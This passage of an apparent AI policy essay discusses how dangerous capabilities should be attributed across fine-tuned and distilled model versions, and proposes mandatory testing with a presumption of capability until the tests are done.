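Whether two versions with different weights count as the same model should depend on how easily someone could turn one into the other. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a public model on published papers and finds that it can now help make a biological weapon. Anyone with the public weights could repeat the work, so the ability should count against both versions. If an army got the same result by training on secret data, outsiders could not easily repeat it, so the ability should count only against the army's version. The European code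 sets a similar standard by requiring testers to match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model.

A distilled model could initially be counted as having its parent's dangerous abilities, because it may have learned them from the parent's outputs. Its owner could then have an ability removed from the record by showing that the distilled model lacks it, using tests as thorough as those run on the parent.

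Attributing abilities across versions also affects how much testing developers do. START I's rule usefully discouraged tests with extra warheads, but if an AI developer avoids testing for a dangerous ability, the model may still have it, and a user may discover it. Drafters who use attribution should therefore make the tests compulsory. Until a developer has done them, its model could be presumed to have every dangerous ability found in models with similar training compute.
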